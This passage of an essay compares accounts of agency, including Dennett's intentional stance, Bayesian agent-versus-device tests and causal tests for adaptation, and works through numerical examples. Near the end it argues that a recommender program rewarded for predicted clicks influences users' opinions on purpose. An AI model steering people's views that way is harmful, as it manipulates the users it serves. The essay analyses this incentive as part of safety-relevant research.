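Chai and Railton's working paper *Agency in Humans and AI* (2025, updated July 2026) includes the internal view in its definitions. It defines agency as a process that occurs at particular times, and an agent as a system whose internal architecture enables it to carry out that process. Under these definitions, a robot vacuum cleaner that is switched off in a cupboard is still an agent, although no agency is occurring.

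The architecture Chai and Railton describe supports seven capacities, each of which comes in degrees. A system can represent its environment, itself and its options, pursue goals, assign expected values to its options, choose between them, plan over time, learn when things turn out differently than expected, and do all this without outside control. They argue that these capacities belong together because they jointly enable a system to pursue a goal as circumstances change. A sponge larva, which can swim towards light, avoid threats and find a place to settle on a reef, has some of them to a low degree. So does a robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room and checks the floor for dust. A grain of sand drifting in the current has none, even if it follows the same path as the larva.

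Chai and Railton are more willing than Barandiaran and colleagues to count machines as agents because they don't ask whose goals a system pursues. The vacuum cleaner they discuss gets its goal from its makers and would lose nothing if the floor stayed dirty. Setting this question aside is reasonable when the aim is to predict what a system will do across a range of situations, but less reasonable if an agent is supposed to be something for which outcomes can go well or badly.

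A list of capacities is hard to apply to an unfamiliar system, such as a culture of living neurons in a dish. Kagan and colleagues therefore look for a condition that researchers can measure in any material. They think outward behaviour alone is a poor guide, because we can't use it to tell agents from good imitations. They divide systems into three classes by how they turn inputs into outputs. A Class I system reacts immediately and has no memory. In a Class II system, the output also depends on past inputs, but the rule that combines past and present stays the same. In a Class III system, the rule itself changes as a result of the system's own activity. In symbols, the output is *R*ₜ = *T*ₜ(*I*ₜ), where *I*ₜ is the input, and the next rule, *T*ₜ₊₁, depends on *T*ₜ and *R*ₜ. Kagan and colleagues propose that an agent must belong to Class III, though belonging to it is not enough.

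They tried their measurements on computer simulations of three simple devices. The first was a switch that stood in for a thermostat. The second was an ideal memristor, an electrical component whose resistance depends on the voltages it has received. The third was a memristor that also adjusted its own sensitivity and baseline in response to its recent activity.

| What they measured | Thermostatic switch | Ideal memristor | Adaptive memristor |
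|---|---|---|---|
| Output plotted against a regularly varying input | Two fixed lines | A loop that retraces itself | A loop that drifts |
| Strength of response as the input speeds up | Constant | Settles at a constant level | Rises markedly |
| Delay between input and output | None | Small and constant | Grows steadily |

A loop in the plot is a sign of memory, because the same input leads to different outputs depending on what came before. A drifting loop suggests that the rule is changing as well. The measurements clearly distinguished the three devices, but Kagan and colleagues do not quantify how adaptive a system is.

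The thermostat that Kagan and colleagues describe is also unusual, because an external timer changes its response regardless of the input, so it has no equivalent of the 19 and 21 °C thresholds. A thermostat with those thresholds needs one bit of memory, which should put it in Class II. They list thermostats under both Class I and Class II, both of which fall short of Class III.

The line between the upper two classes has a deeper difficulty. The adaptive memristor adjusts its sensitivity according to equations that never change. If we count the sensitivity as part of the device's internal state, the device has more memory than an ideal memristor but follows a rule that is just as fixed. Whether it belongs to Class II or Class III then depends on which of its variables we call "state" and which we call "rule". In a brain, there may be good reasons to draw this line in one place, for example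 because some variables change much more slowly than others, but the measurements alone do not determine where it goes.

The adaptive memristor has internal feedback, since its activity changes its later sensitivity and baseline. But none of the three simulations included feedback through an environment, because the experimenters chose the external signals in advance and the devices' outputs had no effect on those signals. A device can therefore meet Kagan and colleagues' necessary condition without influencing what reaches it from outside, though Franklin and Graesser would not count such a device as an agent. Researchers do need to give the device inputs to identify its class, but this makes its surroundings relevant only as a source of evidence.

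### Does the environment come back in?

Critics of the internal view can point out that asymmetry and normativity both concern a system's dealings with its environment. In their full definition, Barandiaran and colleagues call a system an agent "for a particular coupling C with an environment E". For example, the kitten is not the agent when its mother warms it, but it presumably becomes one when it crawls towards her, although its organisation is the same. The definition thus resembles Franklin and Graesser's claim that systems are agents or not with respect to some environment.

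Barandiaran and colleagues would reply that the conditions have in common "an essential role played by the inner organization of the agent". A property can involve something outside a thing and still be due to what the thing is like inside. We can't define solubility without mentioning a liquid, for instance, but salt dissolves in water, and sand doesn't, because of how each is put together. Similarly, if a bacterium and a thermostat's sensor sat in the same sugar solution, only the bacterium would be an agent. Since their surroundings are the same, the difference must lie in the two systems.

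This reply works for the capacity to be an agent, just as salt is soluble even in a dry jar. But Barandiaran and colleagues require more than a capacity. Their agent must actually be regulating its exchanges with the environment and must depend on those exchanges to continue existing. They write that a frozen snapshot of such a system would be a picture of a dead organisation. If a laboratory deep-freezes a bacterium that it can later revive, the cell's structure may be intact, but the processes that made it an agent have stopped. Their account is therefore best understood as a mixed one, on which an agent needs an environment to interact with and its organisation explains why it, unlike other things in the same place, is an agent.

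Another objection, which applies to accounts that require beliefs, is that what someone believes can depend on their surroundings. In 1975, the philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined a planet just like Earth, except that the liquid its inhabitants call "water" has a different chemical composition from ours, though it looks and tastes the same. Putnam argued that a person on Earth and their exact double on the other planet would mean different things by the word, even if neither knew any chemistry, because each is talking about the liquid around them. In 1979, Tyler Burge made a similar argument about beliefs and social surroundings. He described a man who believes that he has arthritis in his thigh, which is impossible because arthritis affects only joints. If the man had grown up among people who used the word more broadly, he would have had a different belief, and perhaps a true one, even if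 nothing inside his body were different.

Externalism is the view that the content of thoughts depends on such surroundings. If it is correct, and if an agent must have beliefs, agency seems to depend on the surroundings too. This dependence would be constitutive, since the surroundings are part of what makes a belief the belief it is.

Putnam's and Burge's examples do not establish this conclusion, however, because they vary only which beliefs a person has, not whether the person has any. The doubles on the two planets both get thirsty and reach for a glass, and both are agents. At most, the examples show that what someone is intentionally doing, such as drinking water, depends partly on where they are.

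To reach the conclusion about agency, an externalist must claim that a system would have no beliefs at all without suitable surroundings. Some do claim this, usually because they think a state is about something only if it has the right kind of history. On that view, a system's history matters more than its present surroundings. Someone moved to Putnam's other planet overnight would wake up with the same beliefs about water as before, so this argument gives no reason to think that a change of surroundings can immediately stop a believer from being an agent.

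Barandiaran and colleagues avoid the objection because their minimal agents need no beliefs. Biehl and Virgo avoid it because their "beliefs" are probabilities of hidden states that need not exist. Yet their example shows why externalism is attractive. When the machine's internal state is 0.648, we can read it as fairly confident that hidden state 1 is the true one. Hidden state 1 could be rain or a customer's liking for a brand, and the machine's organisation fits both readings equally well. If real beliefs have to be about one thing and not another, something besides the machine's organisation must determine what they are about.

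## The view that agency is what best explains behaviour in its setting

In *True Believers* (1981), Dennett argues that having beliefs and desires is nothing more than behaving in ways that one can reliably predict by attributing them. He also argues that a system's connections to the world determine what its states are about when its organisation leaves this open. He writes about believers rather than agents, but his method of prediction starts by treating something as a rational agent, so others have turned his view into an account of agency. On this account, a system is an agent if treating it as one is the best way to explain what it does in its setting.

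### The intentional stance

Dennett distinguishes three ways of predicting what something will do. Someone who takes the physical stance predicts its behaviour from the laws of physics and what it is made of. Someone who takes the design stance assumes that it will work as its designer intended. Most people predict when an alarm clock will ring this way, but the method fails if someone fills the clock with liquid helium.

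To take the intentional stance towards something, one treats it as a rational agent. One works out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose, and what it ought to desire. One then predicts that it will do whatever would best serve those desires if those beliefs were true.

The environment matters as soon as an observer tries to work out what a system believes. Dennett's rule is to attribute to the system a belief in every truth that is relevant to its interests and that its experience has made available. For example, few people would believe a man who watched somebody load a gun and then said he didn't know it was loaded. To apply this rule, the observer has to know where the system has been and what it could detect there.

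The intentional stance works very well on people and fairly well on most mammals. It also works on chess programs, because a player usually has many legal moves but only about half a dozen sensible ones, so an observer who assumes that the program wants to win can ignore most legal moves. Dennett says the stance works a little even on thermostats, apple trees and lightning, and he declines to draw a line between things that really have beliefs and things that we merely find it useful to treat as if they did.

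### The lectern and the Martians

Dennett himself raises the objection that, if successful prediction is enough, anything may seem able to have beliefs. His example is the lectern in the room where he is speaking. Suppose the lectern believes that it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to remain there. A rational agent with this belief and desire would stay put, as the lectern does.

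Dennett disqualifies the lectern because attributing a belief and a desire to it gives us no new predictive power. We already knew that it wouldn't move, and we made up the belief and desire to fit. The same fault affects the decision problem that lets a payroll program pass Biehl and Virgo's test by rewarding it for whatever it does. Nobody can write down that reward without first knowing everything the program does, so the reward doesn't help anyone predict its behaviour.

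This reply seems to make whether something has beliefs depend on how much the observer knows. An engineer can predict a thermostat from its wiring, while someone else may find it easier to think of it as wanting the room to be warm. Dennett agrees that it would be intolerable if something were a believer from one observer's point of view but not from a cleverer observer's. To show that his view avoids this, he adapts Robert Nozick's example of Martians who can predict everything people do from physics alone.

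These Martians watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors, and they correctly predict every movement of his fingers and vocal cords. But he could have placed the order with countless other movements, and the market would have reacted in the same way. If the Martians don't see this, Dennett argues, they have missed a real pattern. The pattern is that all these movements are ways of ordering the shares, and one can only see it by thinking of the broker as someone who wants to buy them.

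The pattern also makes some predictions much easier. Suppose a woman answers the telephone, confirms that the caller is bringing the boss home within the hour, and asks the caller to buy wine on the way. Anyone who overhears her can predict that a car will soon arrive with two people and a bottle of wine. A Martian could make the same prediction only by calculating the car's path through every junction.

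Dennett concludes that people are free to take the intentional stance or not, but that how well it would work is an objective fact. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, an essay on what his view means for AI safety, instead concludes that there is no observer-independent fact about whether a system is an agent. It recommends that researchers discuss how much sense it makes to treat a system as an agent. The recommendation fits Dennett's refusal to draw a sharp line, but the conclusion goes further than he does. He thinks Martians who saw only particles would be missing something about us. He does accept that when people deceive themselves or hold contradictory beliefs, two interpretations may predict their behaviour equally well, and that there is then no further fact about which one is right.

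### Adding sensors and actions to a thermostat

Dennett counts the thermostat among the simplest intentional systems. We might say it believes the room is too cold and wants it to be warmer. However, its mechanism is not specific to heat. Connected to different inputs and outputs, it could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. From its internal organisation, we can infer only that it can register something as too low or too high and respond. Dennett says its states are about a particular boiler because it is attached to that boiler.

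He then imagines improving the thermostat. Engineers give it an eye that can recognise people huddling and shivering, and an ear so that people can tell it how cold they are. They also give it some geography, so that if it learns it is in Winnipeg in December, it can conclude that it is probably somewhere cold. They then enable it to choose the boiler's fuel, buy it from the cheapest reliable dealer and check the weather stripping.

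Each addition makes it harder to use the thermostat for anything else. A float in a water tank could replace the original temperature sensor, but a tank has no counterpart to the people who shiver, complain about the cold or sell fuel. To make the improved thermostat control a train, an engineer would have to find a counterpart on the railway for each of these, and the counterparts would have to vary together as the originals do in a house. Eventually, almost no other environment would suit the device, and Dennett says it then has beliefs about heat and about this particular room.

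He calls the result "a two-way constraint of growing specificity" between a device and its environment. If the device's internal state is fixed, it can work properly only in a very specific environment. If its state can change and we move it elsewhere, its sensors will detect the difference and put it into a new state that suits the new place. For example, if we moved the improved thermostat from Winnipeg to Miami, it would register that nobody was shivering and might stop buying fuel. The simple thermostat has neither constraint, because its "on" state suits a water tank as well as a room and it would not register being moved.

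This is also how Dennett responds to Putnam's thought experiment about a planet with a different kind of water. A person could move there without noticing only if the planet matched Earth in nearly everything they can detect. For a thermostat, a water tank would be similar enough to its original setting. A person's internal organisation therefore narrows down what their beliefs could be about much more than a thermostat's does. But it never leaves only one possibility, and Dennett thinks a person's actual surroundings have to settle the rest, as a thermostat's do.

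Dennett's test concerns only behaviour, but he thinks it severely limits what a believer can be like inside. A general-purpose visual system needs far more complicated machinery than a temperature sensor. Dennett estimates that adding 10% to what a system can take in or do tends to increase its internal complexity by orders of magnitude. A table of responses soon becomes enormous even for Russell and Norvig's simple vacuum cleaner. A brain can't store such a table for everything that might happen to a person, so it must have some compact way of generating suitable responses.

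Dennett thinks the brain may well turn out to use an internal language, in which parts of its states correspond to parts of our beliefs. But he insists that this is a separate hypothesis, because we can be certain that people's behaviour has a pattern without being certain that their brains have a matching one.

The constraint on internal structure is therefore practical rather than logical. If someone could build a machine that looked up every response in a gigantic table, its behaviour would be as predictable from the intentional stance as a person's, so it would be a believer by Dennett's criterion. Most supporters of the standard theory of action would disagree, because a table of responses doesn't contain the internal states they require.

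### A coin detector in two countries

A machine's surroundings can determine what its states mean, even if the machine is too simple to detect a change in those surroundings. In *Evolution, Error and Intentionality* (1988), Dennett describes a coin detector in an American soft-drink machine. He calls the detector a "two-bitser" because "two bits" is slang for a quarter. When someone inserts a quarter, the detector enters a state Dennett calls Q, which we can take to mean that there is a US quarter in the slot.

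Some worthless pieces of metal also put the detector into state Q, and we would call these cases mistakes. But nothing inside the detector makes them mistakes, because its mechanism responds to the metal just as it responds to a quarter. According to Dennett, they are mistakes only because the people who designed, own and use the detector want it to accept quarters.

Now suppose someone ships the detector to Panama. The Panamanian quarter-balboa has different writing on it, but American mints strike it from the same stock as US quarters, and standard vending machines can't tell quarters from the quarter-balboas minted between 1966 and 1984. If the local Pepsi-Cola franchise holder chose the detector because it could recognise these coins, the same physical state now means "quarter-balboa in the slot". Accepting a quarter-balboa would have been a mistake in the United States but is correct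 in Panama, and the reverse is true of a US quarter.

Dennett thinks it matters how the detector got its new function. If it arrived in Panama by accident, the first time it accepted a quarter-balboa would mean nothing, though later times would mean something once somebody noticed it was useful and put it to use. He also imagines that the detector has a counter, which reads 1,435,792 after ten years in the United States. Even if the new owners forget to reset the counter, he says, the detector is right about its first quarter-balboa as long as they selected it to detect quarter-balboas.

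Dennett expects many philosophers to agree with him about the detector but deny that it tells us anything about people. Jerry Fodor and John Searle, for example, think that a machine's states have only the meaning that its users give them, while human thoughts have a meaning of their own. Suppose someone travels to a planet that has no horses but has animals that look just like them. On seeing one, does the traveller think it is a horse or one of these other animals? Fodor and Searle would say that there is a fact about this even if nobody can discover it. Dennett thinks there is no deeper fact, and that we should interpret the traveller by the same rules as the coin detector.

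Whoever is right about this, the example concerns what a system's states mean, not whether the system is an agent. Moving the detector to Panama changes only which of its responses are correct. It still accepts and rejects the same objects, and it is just as easy to predict.

### Comparing agents with devices

Dennett doesn't explain how to calculate whether the intentional stance is the best way to predict a given system. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) propose a method that compares two kinds of explanation for a record of a system's inputs and outputs. A device explanation describes directly how the outputs depend on the inputs and the past. An agent explanation specifies a goal and assumes that the system usually does what is best for achieving it.

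Orseau and colleagues think that the thermostat is a borderline case because it can be described briefly either as a device that starts heating if the temperature is below the setting or as an agent that keeps the temperature close to the setting. The Go program AlphaGo contains a network that can play at a high level without looking ahead. Describing this network as a device would require listing a huge number of apparently arbitrary weights, while it is very easy to say that it wants to win at Go. So there can be a strong case for taking the intentional stance towards a system that merely reacts, although Kagan and colleagues would say that such a system can't be an agent.

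To make the comparison precise, let *x* be the inputs and *y* the outputs. Each device explanation *d* gives the observed outputs some probability, *d*(*y* | *x*). The device mixture, *M*_d, is the average of these probabilities, weighted by how plausible the observer finds each explanation beforehand:

*M*_d(*y* | *x*) = Σ *w*_d *d*(*y* | *x*)

The agent mixture, *M*_g, is a similar average over possible goals. It also allows for agents that make the best move only some of the time. Orseau and colleagues initially treat "agent" and "device" as equally likely, so by Bayes' rule the posterior, which is the probability that the system is an agent given the record, is

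P(agent | *x*, *y*) = *M*_g / (*M*_g + *M*_d).

The wider environment affects only the agent mixture. To work out which moves are best for reaching a goal, an observer needs to know where the walls are and what each move does. A device explanation refers only to the system's own inputs and outputs, so it does not depend on the rest of the environment.

Orseau and colleagues tried the method on a triangle that could move up, down, left or right in a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Device explanations could refer to the triangle's last move and the contents of the square ahead, and agent explanations could give it the goal of reaching any one of the balloons. The table shows the negative log likelihood, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that each mixture assigned to the triangle's moves. Lower numbers are better, and a difference of 1 means that the mixture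 with the lower number made the moves about 2.7 times as probable.

| What the triangle did | Device | Agent | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Went straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| Took 66 steps to reach a balloon that was 36 steps away | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
| Followed the walls | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device, narrowly |

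The device mixture explained the circling and the straight route almost equally well. The verdicts differed because the straight route led to a balloon, so the agent mixture explained that route over 900 times better than the device mixture did. The 66-step route shows that an agent does not have to be efficient. The balloon was hard to reach, so even a roundabout route to it was unlikely unless reaching it was the triangle's goal.

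In these tests, the experimenters chose the triangle's moves, so the triangle had no program of its own for the method to detect. The tests therefore show that the method gives sensible results about movements, but not that it can identify which systems contain goals.

Whether something looks like an agent can also depend on which agents the observer considers. In another test, the triangle headed for one balloon, then turned round and went to a different one. The device mixture scored 64.49 and an agent mixture in which the goal never changed scored 92.14. Lower scores are better, so the triangle looked like a device. When Orseau and colleagues allowed for occasional changes of goal, the agent mixture scored 30.30, and the triangle looked like an agent. They accept this dependence, and call their definition of agency relative and their probabilities subjective.

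Orseau and colleagues also discuss a more ambitious version in which a device can be any computer program, with more weight on shorter programs. But a program can include a goal and a routine for planning how to achieve it, so one can redescribe any agent as a device, and the description becomes longer only by a fixed amount, however much the agent does. They suggest giving less weight to programs that take a long time to run. Agent explanations might then be favoured too easily, because they aren't penalised for the time spent planning, so Orseau and colleagues suggest giving less weight to complicated goals as well. These adjustments are reasonable, but someone has to decide how heavily to penalise each kind of explanation before comparing them.

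### The same ten moves in two corridors

An original example, calculated with Orseau and colleagues' formulas, shows how much the environment can matter. A system that can move up, down, left or right goes right ten times along an empty corridor. The square ahead is empty each time, and the previous move was always to the right, so under the device explanations all ten moves are responses to the same situation. The observer considers only one goal, reaching a red balloon.

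At first, the device mixture gives each of the four possible moves a probability of 1/4. After the system has gone right once, the mixture gives a probability of 2/5 to its going right again, then 3/6, and so on up to 10/13. The device likelihood, which is the probability of all ten moves, is the product of these numbers:

1/4 × 2/5 × 3/6 × … × 10/13 = 1/286

The agent mixture estimates how often the system makes the best move for reaching the balloon. It starts at 1/2 and rises to 2/3, then 3/4, as long as the system keeps making the best move. If the balloon is beyond the far end of the corridor, going right is always best, and the agent likelihood is

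1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × 10/11 = 1/11.

The posterior probability that the system is an agent is then (1/11) / (1/11 + 1/286), or about 96%.

Now suppose that the only way to reach the balloon is through a door above the sixth square, and the system starts on the first. The first five moves are still the best ones. On the sixth square, however, it should go up, and once it has passed the door it should turn back, so the other five moves are all wrong. There are three wrong moves to choose from each time, and 252 ways in which five of ten moves could be the best ones. The agent likelihood is therefore

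(1/3)⁵ × 1/11 × 1/252 = 1/673,596.

The device likelihood is still 1/286, so the probability that the system is an agent is about 0.04%. After five moves, this probability is about 90% in both corridors. One step past the door reduces it to 40%.

The system makes the same movements in both corridors, and only the route to the balloon differs. The device explanations have the same information in both cases, because the door is never in the square ahead. If the system is a toy car that always drives to the right, two identical cars could therefore get opposite verdicts.

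Someone who thinks that being an agent consists in being best explained as one could accept that only the first car is an agent. Agency would then depend constitutively on where the balloon is. It seems more natural to say that the first corridor gave misleading evidence about the car, which would make the dependence epistemic. Dennett can say this too, because he requires a system to be "reliably and voluminously predictable" from the intentional stance, and ten moves in one corridor are not many. If the observer watches the same car in both corridors, the probability that it is an agent, given all twenty moves, falls to about 0.002%.

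The 96% result also depends on which device explanations are available. A ball rolling along the first corridor would make the same ten moves, and an observer could predict them without giving the ball a goal. The device mixture does badly only because it has to learn from scratch that the ball keeps going. If the observer gave half of the mixture's weight to the rule that things keep moving in the same direction, the device likelihood would be slightly more than 1/2 and the probability of agency would fall to about 15%.

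A longer list of goals can have the opposite effect. Suppose the observer of the second corridor also considers the goal of reaching a place beyond the far end, and gives both goals equal weight. The probability of agency rises from 0.04% to about 93%. Adding the second goal is legitimate if the observer had some reason to consider it from the start. But if the observer adds it only after seeing the system pass the door, it is no better justified than attributing to the lectern a desire to stay where it is.

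### How infants and adults use the setting

Psychologists have investigated whether people take the environment into account in this way. *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age* (Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues, 1995) describes an experiment in which infants watched an animation of a small circle approaching a large one by jumping over a rectangle between them. The researchers repeated the animation until the infants lost interest, then removed the rectangle. The small circle then either made the same jump or went straight to the large one.

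Infants tend to look longer at things they don't expect. *The teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (Csibra and Gergely, 1998) reports that infants aged 9 and 12 months looked longer at the small circle's familiar jump than at the straight path, which they had never seen before. The jump likely surprised them because there was no longer anything to jump over. If they had only learned how the circle moved, the straight path should have surprised them instead.

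There are simpler explanations: infants might expect things to go straight to their goals when nothing is in the way, or they might learn during the experiment that this particular circle is efficient. Liu and Spelke (2017), in *Six-month-old infants expect agents to minimize the cost of their actions*, tested these possibilities using only curved paths. Twenty infants first watched a red ball with a face jump over tall barriers, always jumping higher over taller ones. The researchers then replaced these with a very low barrier. The infants looked for an average of 16.24 seconds when the ball made a familiar high jump over it, and 11.35 seconds when it made a new, low jump.

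Since neither path was straight, a preference for straight paths can't explain the difference. In another of Liu and Spelke's experiments, infants expected an efficient jump even from a ball that had jumped high for no reason, so they were not just assuming that an efficient ball would stay efficient.

These results don't show that infants attribute beliefs and desires. Although the 1995 study claimed that infants take the intentional stance, Csibra and Gergely later argued that infants only need to relate an action to its end state and to the obstacles in the way. They compare two explanations of why the chicken crossed the road. "It wanted to be on the other side" attributes a desire to the chicken, while "to get to the other side" mentions only the action and its result. They think that infants start with the second kind of explanation and learn to attribute mental states later, when they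 have to make sense of pretence and of people who act on false beliefs.

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2005), in *Bayesian Models of Human Action Understanding*, developed a mathematical model that accounted both for several of the inferences that infants make and for predictions by adults. In *Action understanding as inverse planning* (2009), Baker and colleagues then tested models of this kind in more detail. They assume that people work backwards from actions to goals using Bayes' rule:

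P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment)

In their first experiment, 16 adults watched 99 short animations of a dot moving through a simple maze with three possible destinations, A, B and C. Each animation paused before the dot arrived, and participants rated how likely each destination was. In some mazes, the wall in the dot's way had a gap.

In two of the conditions, the dot followed exactly the same path, going around the wall and then turning towards B. When the wall was solid, going around it was the quickest way to both A and B, and participants thought both were about equally likely until the dot turned. When the wall had a gap, they thought B was much less likely while the dot was going around, presumably because a dot heading for B would have gone through the gap. They quickly changed their minds once the dot turned towards B.

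In the model that best matched the ratings, the dot usually took an efficient route but occasionally changed its goal. This model's predictions had a correlation of 0.97 with the ratings, compared with 0.82 for a model in which the goal never changed. However, a crude rule based only on the dot's latest move achieved 0.96. In most of the animations the rule and the better models made similar predictions, so this result doesn't mean that people ignore the earlier part of the route. The predictions differed when the dot had gone around a wall with a gap and its latest move fitted A and B equally well. The rule then gave the two destinations almost equal ratings, while participants thought A was nearly twice as likely as B.

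In a second experiment, 16 people saw each path and then judged what the dot's goal had been at an earlier point. The model with changing goals again did best, with a correlation of 0.95, compared with 0.91 for the crude rule and 0.57 for the model with a fixed goal.

In a third experiment, Baker and colleagues showed 23 people complete routes and asked them to predict which way the dot would go from a different starting point. If the dot had made detours through open space, people inferred that it wanted to visit somewhere on the way and expected it to do so again. They did not infer this if a wall explained the detours. A model that allowed for such intermediate goals had a correlation of 0.96 with their answers, compared with about zero for the model with a single fixed goal.

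Baker and colleagues told participants that the dots were intelligent aliens, so the experiments show how people use the environment to identify an agent's goal once they have assumed that it has one. To study that assumption, Baker and colleagues proposed comparing explanations that involve goals with explanations of how lifeless things move. Orseau and colleagues later made such a comparison, and took the idea of allowing for changes of goal from the maze experiments. But they did not test whether their results match human judgements. Even a perfect match would only show when people attribute agency. On Dennett's account, those attributions could be wrong, since people can attribute beliefs and desires to things whose behaviour this doesn't help them predict.

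## The view that agents adapt when the effects of their actions change

A rock may happen to be exactly the right size to block a pipe, but it would be the same size if the pipe were wider. By contrast, a company that sets a price to maximise its profit would probably change that price if it knew its customers had begun to care more about price.

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. They take from Dennett the idea that agents act for reasons, and understand a reason as a result that the agent expects and wants. If an action stops leading to that result, the agent no longer has a reason to do it.

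By this definition, people are agents because they would usually act differently if someone told them that the consequences of their actions had changed. A wall thermostat is not an agent, because it would still switch the heater on whenever the room was cold, even if an engineer had altered the heater so that it cooled the room. Kenton and colleagues do count the thermostat as an agent if the process that created it is considered part of the system.

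### Two objections to judging by behaviour alone

Kenton and colleagues present their definition as an improvement on the method of Orseau and colleagues, which compares explanations that treat a system as an agent with explanations that treat it as a device. They describe this method as testing whether mentioning a goal helps compress a record of the system's behaviour, since an explanation that makes the record probable also allows a shorter description of it.

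They object that this cannot work when a system has very few options. If all it does is choose between left and right, its policy already has a very short description, and mentioning a goal can't make it shorter. The formulas from the corridor example show this. Suppose a mouse repeatedly faces the same choice and always goes right, where it is most likely to find cheese. The device mixture gives its choices probabilities of 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, as it becomes clear that the mouse goes right. The agent mixture gives the same numbers, as it becomes clear that the mouse makes the best move for getting cheese, so after a thousand trips the probability that the mouse is an agent is still 50%.

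They also object that the method considers only what a system does, so it may mistake something that is useful by accident, like the rock, for an agent. The toy car that always drives to the right is a better example than the rock, because "it stays where it is" is a short and accurate device explanation of the rock. The method gave the car a 96% probability of being an agent when it was in a corridor where the balloon happened to be straight ahead.

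Orseau and colleagues could reply that an observer should collect more varied evidence. Suppose the mouse makes ten trips to the right. The cheese then moves to the left, and once the mouse has learned this, it makes ten trips to the left. If the device explanations still treat every trip as the same situation, the device likelihood is 1/3,879,876 and the agent likelihood is 1/21, so the probability that the mouse is an agent is over 99.99%. If the mouse had instead kept going right for all twenty trips, that probability would be about 0.0005%.

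Both approaches can use the same evidence. But Orseau and colleagues judge whether a system is an agent by its recorded behavior, whereas Kenton and colleagues count a mouse as an agent if it would follow the cheese to a new place, even if nobody ever moves the cheese.

### The mouse on the ice

Kenton and colleagues explain their method with the example of a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse steps left or right, but the floor is icy. With probability *p* = 0.75 it ends up on the side it stepped towards, and otherwise it slips to the opposite side. The cheese is on the right with probability *q* = 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The mouse gets a utility of 1 if it reaches the cheese and 0 if it doesn't.

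Three object-level variables describe a particular trip: the mouse's step, its final position, and its utility. Each has a mechanism variable that determines how it depends on the variables that directly affect it. The mechanism for the step is the mouse's policy, the mechanism for the position is *p*, and the mechanism for the utility is *q*.

An experimenter can intervene on either kind of variable. An object-level intervention affects one trip, for example by pushing the mouse into the left square. The mouse settled on its policy after earlier trips, so the intervention cannot change it. A mechanism intervention changes *p* or *q* on every trip, so the mouse can learn about the change and adjust. Adaptation, as defined, is a response to a mechanism intervention.

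If the mouse steps right, it gets the cheese either by keeping its footing when the cheese is on the right or by slipping when the cheese is on the left. Its chance of success is therefore *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*), which is 0.675 + 0.025, or 70%. If it steps left, its chance is 30%. The table gives the results for other settings.

| *p* (goes the way it steps) | *q* (cheese on the right) | Success if it steps right | Success if it steps left | Better choice |
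|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 70% | 30% | Right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 30% | 70% | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 30% | 70% | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 70% | 30% | Right |
| 0.75 | 0.6 | 55% | 45% | Right |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 50% | 50% | Neither |

A mouse that wants cheese will start going left if *q* falls from 0.9 to 0.1. It will also start going left if the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse usually ends up on the wrong side. But if both changes happen at once, going right is best again, and an experimenter might conclude that the mouse doesn't respond to changes at all. A change in *q* from 0.9 to 0.6 wouldn't reveal anything either, because right is still the better choice. When *p* is 0.5, both choices succeed half the time wherever the cheese is, so nothing the mouse does can show whether it wants the cheese.

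### How the algorithms find decisions and utilities

The method of Kenton and colleagues starts by testing whether one variable directly affects another. The experimenter holds all the other variables fixed, varies the first and checks whether the second changes. If it does, the experimenter draws an arrow from the first to the second. In the mouse's case, this produces arrows from both *p* and *q* to the policy.

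The experimenter must then work out which variable the mouse cares about for its own sake. When *q* is 0.5, the mouse is equally likely to find cheese on either side, so its position makes no difference to its utility. If changes in the ice then have no effect on its policy, the mouse cared about its position only as a means of getting cheese. The equivalent test for utility leaves the arrow from *q* to the policy in place, because nothing else in the model depends on utility. But this arrow disappears when *p* is 0.5 and the mouse's steps no longer affect where it ends up. The policy therefore responds to the cheese because the mouse's steps can help it get there.

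Kenton and colleagues call an arrow that behaves this way "terminal". A second algorithm classifies a variable as a decision if a terminal arrow points to its mechanism, and as a utility if a terminal arrow leaves its mechanism. In this example, the step is a decision, getting the cheese is the utility, and the position is neither.

The same reasoning applies to whether a system influences something on purpose. Consider a program that recommends articles and is rewarded for the clicks that a model of the user predicts. In 2021, Tom Everitt (one of Kenton's co-authors) and others argued that such a program has no incentive to change people's opinions, because its reward depends only on a model of their original opinions. But developers usually fit such models to records of past clicks, which reflect how earlier recommendations changed people's minds. If people's opinions responded differently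 to recommendations, the fitted model would be different, and so would the program's policy. By the adaptation test, then, the program does influence opinions on purpose.

Kenton and colleagues prove that their algorithms give the right answer, but only under strong assumptions. Agents must always maximise their expected utility, whatever the experimenter changes. They must also break ties the same way each time, because otherwise a mouse that varied its choice when *p* was 0.5 would seem to be responding to something. The experimenter must be able to impose any relationship between a variable and its causes. Finally, only decisions may have terminal arrows pointing to their mechanisms. This last assumption comes close to assuming the answer, since it excludes anything that adapts like a decision without being one. Under weaker assumptions, the algorithms still find the decisions but may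 wrongly identify other variables as decisions too.

Even then, the algorithms don't always identify the correct number of agents. If a person and a robot work together and share a utility, the second algorithm assigns all their decisions to a single agent. Whether a variable counts as a decision or a utility also depends on which other variables the modeller includes.

The condition that the agent must know about the change causes a more basic problem. An experimenter can tell a person that the ice has become more slippery, but a mouse has to find out by slipping. If the mouse's policy stays the same, this may be because it isn't an agent or because it hasn't noticed the change yet. The opposite problem is that a person may notice too quickly and walk differently after a single slip, whereas the model assumes that the policy stays fixed during a journey.

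MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, in their series *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*, suggest that adaptation is a matter of degree. One can measure how quickly a system adapts, how much adapting improves its results, and how many kinds of change it can cope with, including changes to its goal. For example, a person can adapt quickly to the cold by putting on a coat, while a species may take many generations to evolve warmer fur.

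### The coin at the end of the level

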